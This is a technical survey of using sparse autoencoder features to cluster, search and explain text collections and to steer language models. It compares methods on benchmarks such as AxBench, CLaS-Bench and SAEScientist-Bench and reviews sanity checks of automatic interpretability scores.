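Ordinary embeddings tend to group texts by topic. With labelled features, an analyst can discard the irrelevant ones and cluster texts by the rest. Jiang and colleagues measure the similarity of two documents as the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either.

Researchers clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems using only the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning". One of the three groups used words such as "first" and "then", another used "so" and "since", and the last gave direct calculations. Ordinary embeddings and embeddings from a model that accepts instructions about what to represent both grouped the same solutions by subject, such as money or time. But the feature clusters were less distinct. A language model given only the cluster descriptions put 55% to 75% of the solutions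 back in the right group, compared with 42% to 98% for ordinary embeddings.

Clustering failed on tweets that people had sorted by sentiment or emotion. If the autoencoder has many features for kinds of sadness and few for surprise, the clusters may separate kinds of sadness instead of separating sadness from surprise.

Retrieval by property needs no edit to a query's embedding. The user describes a property, a program finds features with matching labels, and each document's score is a weighted sum of its activations on those features. The main baseline has a language model write phrases that a matching document might contain, then searches for them with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The table gives mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when matching documents come earlier in the ranking:

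| Collection | Ordinary embeddings | Features | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts to chatbots | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning by a model | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

Features were clearly better on three collections, worse on one and about equal on two. Combining the two methods worked best on every collection except the reasoning texts, so the methods evidently find different documents.

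One query was for answers in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. A plain embedding search returned a text *about* a model losing track of a conversation, while a search using the features returned a French text that kept repeating "de la peur". The features did much worse than the embedding search on requests for a story (0.110 against 0.719) and on sexually explicit text (0.063 against 0.436). Goodfire had removed many features for harmful content, which may explain the low score on sexually explicit text.

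### Changes in OpenAI's models and a stray phrase in Tulu-3

Jiang and colleagues used the tools to study how OpenAI's models changed across five versions, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. They collected each model's answers to 1,000 prompts and kept the features that became more common with every newer model. Five different numbers in random order are increasing one time in 120, so about 500 of the 61,521 labelled features could pass this filter by chance. The researchers therefore looked at the largest increases and had a judge check the resulting hypotheses. Newer models gave more nuanced explanations with trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 onwards they offered personalised follow-ups.

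The researchers also searched for features of prompts that had become more closely linked to features of answers. From about 70 such pairs, they chose one that linked role-play to the personification of objects and tested it on 185 new role-play prompts. The newer models personified objects more often, and GPT-5 did so almost every time.

The second case study concerns Tulu-3, a chat model trained from Llama 3.1 8B. In 10,000 of its training examples, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts were correlated with a feature for "hope" in the answers, because many solutions ended with "I hope it is correct." A language model that searched the same data did not find this pattern.

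Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts to find out what Tulu-3 had learned. Tulu-3 produced the phrase when a mathematics problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes did so for programming problems of the same form. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never produced it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that had generated the training data. This result is stronger evidence than the others because the correlation led to a prediction about a model's behaviour, and the new prompts confirmed it.

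### Features as hypotheses about an outcome

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, present HypotheSAEs, a method for answering questions about text that concern a particular outcome, such as why readers click on one headline and ignore another. Unlike Jiang and colleagues, they train a new autoencoder for each collection, on embeddings of whole texts from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The autoencoders are small, with 32 to 4,096 features.

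A regression then predicts the outcome from the activations. An L1 penalty on its coefficients sets most of them to zero, and the researchers adjust the penalty until 20 features remain. GPT-4o writes three candidate labels for each feature after reading ten texts with high activations and ten with low ones. GPT-4o-mini applies each candidate to 200 more texts, and the label with the best F1 score becomes a hypothesis. Finally, GPT-4o-mini marks which held-out texts fit each label, and a second regression tests whether the labels still predict the outcome. This test uses the labels and not the activations, so a predictive feature with a bad label will usually fail.

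Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a label can lose. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

|S(label) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / q

where q is the share of texts without the label's property or the share without the feature, whichever is smaller. Suppose precision is 0.9, recall is 0.8 and q is 0.95. The right-hand side is 0.21, so a feature with a difference of 0.30 guarantees only 0.09 for its label. A better label gives a stronger guarantee.

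The choice of label also made a large difference in practice. Movva and colleagues generated ten labels for each of 20 features of restaurant reviews and compared the best with the worst. Together, the best labels explained 76% of the variance in ratings and the worst explained 61%. For one feature, the best label, about disputes over bills and refunds, explained 10% by itself, while the worst, about restaurants responding to complaints in general, explained almost nothing.

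They used three collections: pairs of headlines that the website Upworthy had shown to readers at random, restaurant reviews from Yelp, and speeches from the US Congress of 2005–07. The outcomes were which headline got more clicks, the star rating and the speaker's party. BERTopic groups texts into topics by their embeddings. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and labels its neurons. HypoGeniC has a language model propose hypotheses from examples. The table shows how many of each method's 20 hypotheses were statistically significant, after a correction for testing 20 at once:

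| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Time for speeches | Cost for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 3 minutes | $0.19 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 15 hours | $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 10 hours | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs also predicted the outcomes best, except on reviews, where HypoGeniC was slightly ahead. But several of HypoGeniC's review hypotheses, such as disappointment with the overall experience, nearly restate the rating. Writing only one label per feature cut the cost of running HypotheSAEs on the speeches to $0.15, and 14 hypotheses were still significant.

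Headlines got more clicks when they mentioned surprise or shock and fewer when they asked the reader a question. The hypotheses added to earlier research on the same data. Counts of phrases that economists had linked to each party predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a longer run raised this to 0.74.

The count of significant hypotheses slightly overstates the method's success. With 12,000 held-out speeches, even tiny effects are significant. The hypothesis about economic growth counts, although it changes the chance that a speaker is Republican by only one percentage point. Several of the hypotheses about reviews are also variations on rude staff. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the procedural phrase "I ask unanimous consent". Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, so this probably reflects who was running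 the proceedings rather than what the party believed.

Some information is lost before the features are labelled. On headlines, replacing the embeddings with the autoencoder's activations lowered the AUROC by 0.08. A larger autoencoder did not help, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train it.

Since the features exist before the regression, researchers can change the statistical analysis without retraining. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) selects features while accounting for other variables. This matters if, for example, a property predicts success in one period and failure in another, because the two effects can cancel out in the combined data. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes generating many features and applying formal tests to all of them.

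### Choosing the concepts first

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially good for discovering unknown concepts but may be less effective for acting on known ones. An analyst who already knows the concepts can instead start with their names and measure how close each text is to them.

Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, do this with the categories of Wikipedia. They embed each category's name with the same model as the texts. A text with embedding x then gets the list

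(sim(x, c₁), sim(x, c₂), …, sim(x, cₙ))

where cᵢ is the embedding of the i-th name and sim is the cosine similarity. This needs no training and no labels. The top level has 37 categories and the third has 3,467, so their algorithm adds detail only where a collection needs it. It repeatedly finds the category closest to the texts and adds its best subcategories, until there are 768.

Simhi and Markovitch trained one classifier on the embeddings and another on the lists, then compared their predictions to see whether the lists preserved the information in the embeddings. The two classifiers agreed on 96% of BBC news texts, but on only 61% of posts from 20 online discussion groups. As Simhi and Markovitch point out, agreement doesn't prove that the names mean anything. The classifiers would agree perfectly even if someone named each coordinate of the embedding with a random English word.

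They therefore had three graduate students guess which of two classes a text belonged to, using only its three closest categories. In most tests, the classifier trained on embeddings had classified about half of the texts correctly and the rest incorrectly, so a student who always gave the true class would agree with it about 50% of the time. The students' majority vote agreed with the classifier on 65% to 85% of the texts, which suggests that the categories reveal how the embedding model represents a text, including its mistakes. These percentages are rough because there were about 20 texts per collection.

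An analyst who chooses the concepts cannot discover one that is missing from the list. Simhi and Markovitch left out sentiment analysis because their categories had no concepts for it. Similarity to a concept's name also tends to measure what a text is about, so it could miss texts that repeat themselves without mentioning repetition, which the embedding search also missed.

A trained autoencoder also has a fixed list of features, though nobody chose it by hand. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the hidden-document test with a 16,000-feature autoencoder for the small model Gemma 2 2B, it recovered none of the patterns. It had no feature whose label mentioned Croatian or Slavic languages. Absorption adds a less visible gap. A broad feature can be inactive in documents that have the property, so counting the documents where it is active gives too low a number. For a concept known in advance,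 it may be safer to have a language model check each document directly, if the collection is small enough.

### Learning features from tokens or passages

Jiang and colleagues find features in single tokens and pool them afterwards, while Movva and colleagues start from an embedding of the whole text. Wang and colleagues, who doubled the share of features with a clear meaning by averaging passages, also tested how this choice affects later tasks.

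One test examined how well features detect backtracking, where a writer abandons a plan and tries another. Backtracking often comes with cue words such as "wait", but "wait" also appears in sentences with no reasoning. Wang and colleagues chose the best backtracking feature from each autoencoder, then rewrote passages to remove the cue words while keeping the change of plan. The feature learned from averaged passages still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while features from two autoencoders trained on tokens detected under 5%. With the original wording, however, one of the token-level autoencoders detected reasoning in general best.

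Another version of the autoencoder reads one passage and predicts the average vector of a neighbouring passage, which favours a shared subject over exact wording. It was tested on finding the other passage from the same document when the two had few words in common. It ranked the right passage in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level autoencoder. Part of this advantage is unsurprising, since this version was trained on pairs of passages from the same document.

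These results favour passages for subjects and lines of reasoning. They are not conclusive for Jiang and colleagues' method, because in the retrieval test Wang and colleagues averaged the token activations instead of taking the maximum. Averages can also obscure a property that occupies only a few words. A closing phrase of six tokens makes up 1.2% of the average over a 500-token solution, so an autoencoder trained on averages could easily have missed the odd ending in Tulu-3's data.

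### An interface for analysts

With thousands of features, an analyst needs help deciding which to read first. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for Jupyter notebooks that ranks features by how they relate to a classifier's mistakes. The features come from the classifier's own token vectors rather than from a separate model.

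The example model sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. For each of 6,144 features, SAEfarer counts how many of the articles that activate the feature have each combination of true and predicted class. The analyst picks a combination, such as science articles classified as business, and sees the features for which it makes up the largest share of those articles. The table also shows how often each feature is active, which helps because a feature active in only two articles would get 100% if both were misclassified this way. For a chosen feature, the tool displays excerpts and a chart of activation against predicted class, and the analyst can type in a sentence to see whether it activates the feature.

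Kerrigan and colleagues tried the tool with five doctoral students researching interpretability, who each spent 30 minutes exploring the news model. The students found the rankings helpful but wanted to see whole articles, because they often could not tell from a short excerpt whether the model or the article's official class was wrong. Copying an excerpt into the test box did not always reproduce the activations, because they depend on the surrounding text. Most students wanted to see all the features active in one article, and some complained that many features had no clear meaning. The study collected opinions but did not measure whether the tool helped anyone find real errors in the classifier.

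## Editing the features of a text-generating model

Prism and the search tools edit a finished embedding. A text-generating model has one vector per token at every layer, so whoever edits it must choose a layer. The program then changes the vectors at that layer, usually for every token of the prompt and the answer. As in Prism, it can add a fixed amount of the feature direction or clamp the feature's activation. Unlike a finished embedding, the edited vectors then pass through the remaining layers before the model picks a word. These layers are not linear, so doubling the strength of an edit may not double its effect. Each word the model writes also becomes part of the input for the next one, so the effect can build up over a long answer.

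The effect of raising a feature depends on the layers that follow it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) strongly raised a feature in layer 8 of Google's Gemma 2 2B that is active on the word "primary", and the model wrote "school" repeatedly. The later layers apparently processed every token as if it were "primary" and predicted the word that usually follows. Raising a feature for hair in layer 22, close to the output, made the model write "hair" itself.

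### Golden Gate Claude

In the best-known edit of this kind, Anthropic turned up one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and let users talk to the edited model for 24 hours in May 2024 (*Golden Gate Claude*). The feature came from a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and was active on pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and on mentions of it in languages including English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. In experiments for *Scaling Monosemanticity*, researchers clamped the feature to ten times its highest observed activation.

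The bridge then appeared in answers to almost any question. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison asked for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", with the explanation that the name suited the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables".

The demonstration clearly showed that the feature affected the output, but not that editing features is a good way to control a model, since a user could also have told the model to keep mentioning the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the early experiments as qualitative and then reports a test involving social biases. A broad comparison with other methods followed three months later.

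### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared feature edits with prompting, fine-tuning and several simpler kinds of direction. The tests used two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B models, with 500 concepts per layer drawn from Neuronpedia's list of feature labels. Each sparse autoencoder edit added the direction of the feature labelled with the chosen concept.

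The other methods learned each concept from examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included the concept, and the model under test supplied 72 ordinary answers. The simplest method, difference of means, subtracts the average token vector of the second group from that of the first:

w = average(with concept) − average(without concept)

To test an edit, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten everyday instructions and let it write up to 128 tokens for each. GPT-4o-mini graded every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept, whether it related to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

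score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. This rule is sensible because an answer that only repeats "bridge" is useless. But some answers can be good even when the average is low. An average of 0.165 could come from 11% of answers scoring 1.5 and the rest scoring zero.

Each method was tested at 14 strengths per concept. Five of the instructions were used to pick the best strength, and the other five to measure the result. The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is a separate test of how well a method recognises texts containing the concept, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

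| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction per concept) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.157 | 0.917 |
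| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the autoencoder. Difference of means was much closer to the autoencoder. It also scored poorly, but beat the autoencoder on about 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction, so using only one direction does not explain the autoencoder's low score. ReFT-r1's direction is trained to make the model write about the concept, while those from difference of means and sparse autoencoders are not.

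The last three rows show that a method can be good at detecting a concept but poor at steering the model to produce it. A linear probe, a direction trained to tell the two groups of texts apart, was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

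AxBench tests a feature and its label together, so if the label is wrong, an edit can do exactly what the feature does inside the model and still get a concept grade of zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their result partly reflects poor labels, since Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract properties. Difference of means does not have this problem, because its training examples come from the label.

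Clamping, the method behind Golden Gate Claude, averaged only 0.088. This is odd because a sparse feature is inactive on most tokens, where clamping and addition should make the same edit. The published formula for clamping omits the step that sets weak activations to zero. If the program also omitted it, clamping would have shifted each token by a different amount, but the paper does not establish whether it did.

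### Selecting features by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench had edited the wrong features. They separated features that mainly respond to something in the input, like "primary" in layer 8, from features that mainly promote certain words in the output, like "hair" in layer 22. They computed an output score for each feature to find the second kind.

The first step multiplies the feature's direction by the table that the model uses to turn its last vector into word probabilities. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction favours most. The model then reads the neutral words "In my experience," while a strong edit raises the feature. Of the 20 tokens, let t be the one that now ranks highest among all possible next tokens, with probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens. The output score is the increase, compared with the unedited model, in

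(1 − r/V) · p

The score is close to 1 if the edit makes one of the expected tokens almost certain, and close to 0 if the edit has no such effect. The hair feature scored 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. High scores were rare in the first half of the model's layers and common in the last third. Few features were good at both recognising and promoting the same tokens.

They then repeated the AxBench test on the 9B model, leaving out features with low output scores. The last three rows are AxBench's own figures for other methods.

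| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, repeated with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtering out features multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and by 1.2 in layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report compares their best result with AxBench's original one. Their own repetition had already raised the scores before they removed any features, and it accounted for about three quarters of the gain in layer 31.

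The filtered averages also cover only the features that passed, whereas the figures for ReFT-r1 and LoRA cover all 500 concepts. The concepts that remain may be easier for every method. The filter also doesn't help a user who wants one of the discarded concepts. It is still useful in practice because it takes about six seconds per feature and needs no examples of the concept.

### Better labels from Stack Exchange

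The second reply changed the labels as well as the features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, took their labels from Stack Exchange, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched features to tags on 11 forums, including those for cooking, law and sports. A feature counts as predicting a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. The match is scored by a version of F1:

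F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, FP the number where it predicts the tag wrongly, and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. The weight w adjusts for how common the tag is. With Jørgensen and Hansen's settings, if a tag is found on 1% of posts, a false prediction counts about ten times as much as a missed post. This favours features that are rarely active outside the topic. Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches.

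On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Some answers were quite good. With the "alcohol" feature raised, the model correctly gave "Bonsoir" as the French for "good evening", then added a warning about drinking too much. Others scored poorly. With the "China" feature raised, the model answered a request for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which received full marks for the concept but zero overall.

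The experiment does not fully support their title's claim that autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". They compared their scores on the Stack Exchange topics with the scores LoRA and difference of means got on AxBench's 500 concepts, many of which are vaguer than "baseball", and did not run those two methods on the new topics. They did rerun prompting, which also scored higher with the new labels and still outperformed the feature edits, so LoRA might well have improved too. The same procedure failed on Llama 3.1 8B, which they could not steer well at all. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, dlouapre separately tried to recreate the Anthropic demonstration with an open model and got better results than AxBench would suggest, but these again fell short of a plain instruction in the system prompt.

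### What changed between the tests

The three studies differ in more than the choice of features:

| | AxBench | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 500 per layer, drawn from Neuronpedia | The same, minus those with low output scores | The 50 best matches with forum tags |
| Labels | Neuronpedia's | Neuronpedia's | The tags |
| Edit | Adds the direction | Raises the activation and discards the reconstruction error | Clamps the activation and keeps the error |
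| How they set the strength | Judge's scores on five other instructions | Number of concept words, balanced against fluency | Judge's scores, cross-validated on 20 instructions |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini (the paper mentions both) |
| Layers of the 9B model | 20 and 31 | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |

Jørgensen and Hansen also list as a difference that AxBench used the same strength for every feature. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for each concept.

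A less visible change, in the order of averaging, may explain part of the unfiltered gain in Arad and colleagues' repetition. AxBench computes the harmonic mean of the grades for each answer and then averages the results. Arad and colleagues first average each grade over five answers and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer includes the concept but ignores the instruction, with grades of 2, 0 and 2, and another does the reverse, with 0, 2 and 2. The first method scores both answers zero, so their average is zero. The second method averages the grades to 1, 1 and 2, which gives a score of 1.2. The second method never gives a lower score than the first, and it gives a higher one whenever an edit swings between too weak and too strong. Arad and colleagues suggest instead that the different instructions or an unstable judge raised the scores.

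Jørgensen and Hansen's study is better evidence that selection matters, because it includes a control group of 100 random features with Neuronpedia's labels, which went through the same procedure. These did about as badly as in AxBench, so clamping, the judge and the way of setting the strength can't explain the improvement. The labels alone can't explain it either, since the selected features beat the random ones even with their old Neuronpedia labels. Removing the output-score filter made little difference, which is surprising given how much Arad and colleagues emphasised it. Perhaps a feature that is active almost only on posts about one topic usually promotes that topic as well, which would make the filter less necessary.

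Together, the replies show that AxBench's figure of 0.165 is typical of a feature picked at random from a public list, and that a carefully chosen feature can score several times higher. None of the three studies found feature edits that matched prompting.

### Controlling the language of an answer

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) avoids the problem of bad labels by testing a property that a program can check, the language of the answer. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages, and the edit has to make the model answer in a chosen language whatever the question's language. The final score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and a judge's rating of how relevant the answers are.

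For Llama 3.1 8B, the simple direction is the average token vector in the target language minus the average in the source language. The autoencoder version takes the same difference between average *activations* and decodes it. The averages over all languages were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Simple direction | 84.5 |
| Neurons selected for each language | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 |
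| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Autoencoder version of the simple direction | 42.3 |

The autoencoder version came fairly close for Chinese (85.4 against 97.6) and failed for Vietnamese (11.3 against 96.9). The simple direction also failed in some languages with less training data, scoring 15.6 for Maltese and 49.8 for Swahili, where the English instruction scored 68.7 and 83.8.

The 42-point gap doesn't clearly show that autoencoders are worse, because the two methods edited different layers and their strengths aren't directly comparable. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the simple direction worked best at layer 20 and the autoencoder at layer 25. Public autoencoders existed for only some of the layers, so the autoencoder method had fewer to choose from. *CLaS-Bench* also reports that edits in later layers need more strength. Both methods used a strength of 5, but this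 is the length of the edit for the simple direction and the length of the change in the list of activations for the autoencoder. The decoder can turn that change into a longer or shorter edit.

The algebra suggests a fairer test. Write x̄ for an average token vector, z̄ for the average activations and ē for the average reconstruction error, with T for the target language and S for the source. Since every vector is its reconstruction plus its error,

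D(z̄_T − z̄_S) = (x̄_T − x̄_S) − (ē_T − ē_S)

The left side is the autoencoder's direction before scaling, and the first bracket on the right is the simple direction. In the same layer, they differ only by the part of the language difference that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Testing both in layer 25 with edits of equal length would show how much that part matters. Without that test, the result supports using the simple direction for this task but does not show that the autoencoder's features cause the gap.

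### Predicting the effect of an edit

Researchers usually find features by looking for activations that correlate with a behaviour, then edit the highest-ranked ones. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examined whether such rankings predict the effect of an edit. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Clamping the top-ranked feature to zero hardly changed this probability, while clamping the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. They chose this example after seeing the results, but it shows that a feature's rank can be a poor guide to the effect of editing it.

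For example, suppose two coordinates of a vector are always equal in ordinary text, and the model's output depends only on the second. Across many texts, the output rises by 1 whenever the first coordinate rises by 1, so a regression predicts that raising the first coordinate will raise the output. But an edit that changes only the first coordinate has no effect on the output. Ordinary text cannot reveal this, because the two coordinates are always equal there. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions about the model, data on activations and outputs cannot determine the effect of an edit that moves the vector in a direction in which ordinary texts do not vary.

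The model's gradient does contain this information. It measures how the output would respond to a tiny change in each coordinate, and one backward pass per prompt is enough to compute it. If Δ is the change that an edit makes to the vectors and F is the output, the predicted effect is the average of

Δ · ∇F

Guo and colleagues compared this with predictions from regression in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming capitals, giving opposites and doing simple arithmetic. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer.

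For small edits, the gradient matched the real effect almost exactly, while the regression slopes were typically 130 to 400 times too large. For edits that clamped a single feature to zero, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of the cases where the edit had any effect. The regression was correct in 17% to 35% of them. This is worse than chance partly because the regression used only the last token of the prompt. It predicted no change for the many features that were active only on earlier tokens, and those predictions counted as wrong.

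The gradient also helped to choose features. For every model and task, clamping sets chosen with the gradient changed the answers to new prompts more than clamping sets chosen by correlation or regression. The gradient outperformed a more elaborate statistical method less consistently, with a better average in three of the four models.

These predictions were mostly good for an edit as large as the feature's highest observed activation, but at five times that size, most were off by more than half of the real effect. The Golden Gate experiment used ten times the highest activation, so a gradient could not have reliably predicted its effect. The study also measured the probability of a single answer, which is much simpler than a long text that must stay fluent and on topic. This may be why Jørgensen and Hansen could find useful features from activations alone. They needed features that would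 bring up a topic at some strength, and they found that strength by trial.

### Agents that look for features

A single autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features, so researchers would like to leave the search to AI agents. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts each, such as Portuguese text, job postings and descriptions of symptoms. For each concept, the agent had to find the best feature among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It could write test texts, see which features they activated, and compare candidates before submitting one. Tan and colleagues then compared its choice with a reference feature that experts had selected.

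Each choice gets three scores. Rank measures how strongly the feature is active on the concept relative to all other features, on a scale where the expert's choice gets 100. Selectivity is 100 if the feature is more active on every text with the concept than on any text without it. For steering, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how far the edited model's answers express the concept. The steering score is the gain in this rating over the unedited model or a random edit of the same length, whichever did better, as a percentage of the maximum.

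| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 100 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (lowest overall) | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts, and about half as good at finding features that steer the model. Some of their work was careful. For example, when Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature for cats, it tested a promising candidate on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw that the feature responded to both, and rejected it because it was detecting the letters "cat".

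Other mistakes came from misreading good experiments. In one search for a Portuguese feature, the same agent wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). That feature had no effect on the model's language. GLM-5.2 tested its symptom feature on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, got an activation of 70.25, and dismissed that value as negligible.

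The steering gap probably overstates the agents' weakness. Their tool reported only activations, so they could not try an edit before submitting a feature. At least some of the expert features came from Neuronpedia's steering examples, which people had presumably picked because they worked. In the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature with a rank score of only 3.97 that steered slightly better than the expert's (88.8 against 85.0), which it could not have known from the activations. A test that also let agents run edits, or compute the gradients that Guo and colleagues recommend, would better measure their ability.

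## Tests of whether the automatic scores measure the labels

Users of these tools often have only an automatic score to help them decide whether to trust a label. O'Neill and colleagues also used scores to choose features for their feature families and search edits, and Lee used them to choose training settings. A high score is evidence for a label only if a wrong label would have scored lower, and evidence that the feature is meaningful only if a meaningless feature would also have scored lower. Several groups have tested whether these conditions hold, almost entirely on token vectors.

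### Autoencoders trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on randomised versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced the trained weights with random ones of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest, and in a third they used the models as they were before training. As a control, they used a trained model but replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

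Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. In many settings the labels for random models scored about as well as those for trained models, and both scored far better than the control.

This can happen because a random model still gives each word its own consistent vector, so an autoencoder can find features for single words. One feature from a random version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on "Christian", both in the name of Hans Christian Andersen and in a sentence about Christian leaders. A label such as "the word 'Christian'" would be accurate and deserve a high score. But the feature would reflect only which word was in the text, not anything the model had learned about Christianity.

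To check whether such features explained the result, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is zero when the feature is active on a single token, and it grows as the activation spreads over more of them. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, while in random models it was mostly lower and did not rise. Features in random models also tended to have worse labels when they covered more tokens, whereas some features in trained models covered many tokens and still had good labels.

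Bricken and colleagues had seen much the same in 2023, when they trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its features were each active on a single token, and the researchers could not make sense of most of the others. Heap and colleagues' result concerns the average score, which does not show the difference between a feature for one word and a feature for an idea that many words can express. They do not conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models.

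### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and stopped part of the autoencoder from learning. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, they fixed the encoder, the part that determines which texts activate each feature.

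The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 features, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The label score is similar to detection and gives the share of correct answers on 50 activating and 50 random texts. Probing tests how well a small classifier can recognise a property such as sentiment from a single feature, with guessing scoring 0.50. Editing tests whether a change to the activations can alter one property without altering another, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still naming French as the city's language.

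| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Label score | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | About 30% of features above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say in summary that random baselines match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. (The paper gives the baseline's label score as both 0.87 and 0.88.) These figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline did that well on all three. Across several layers and models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

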